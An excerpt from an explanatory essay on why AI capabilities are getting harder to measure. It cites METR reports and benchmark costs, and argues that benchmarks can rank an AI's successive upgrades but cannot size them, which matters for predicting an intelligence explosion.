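Models are also becoming too capable for the existing tests, which is partly why METR found research skills harder to measure in November 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most tasks behind its original measure took people eight hours or less. Longer replacements cost far more than earlier tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that even the hundred thousand dollars spent on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, shocked many academics in 2024.

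Choosing the better of two versions of an AI is easier than measuring how capable either one is. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. That ranking is enough for an AI to decide whether to keep an upgrade, as long as the test is hard enough to separate the versions. To work out whether its upgrades are getting larger or smaller, the AI needs a scale that measures the size of each improvement, and the growth models can't be used to predict an explosion without one.
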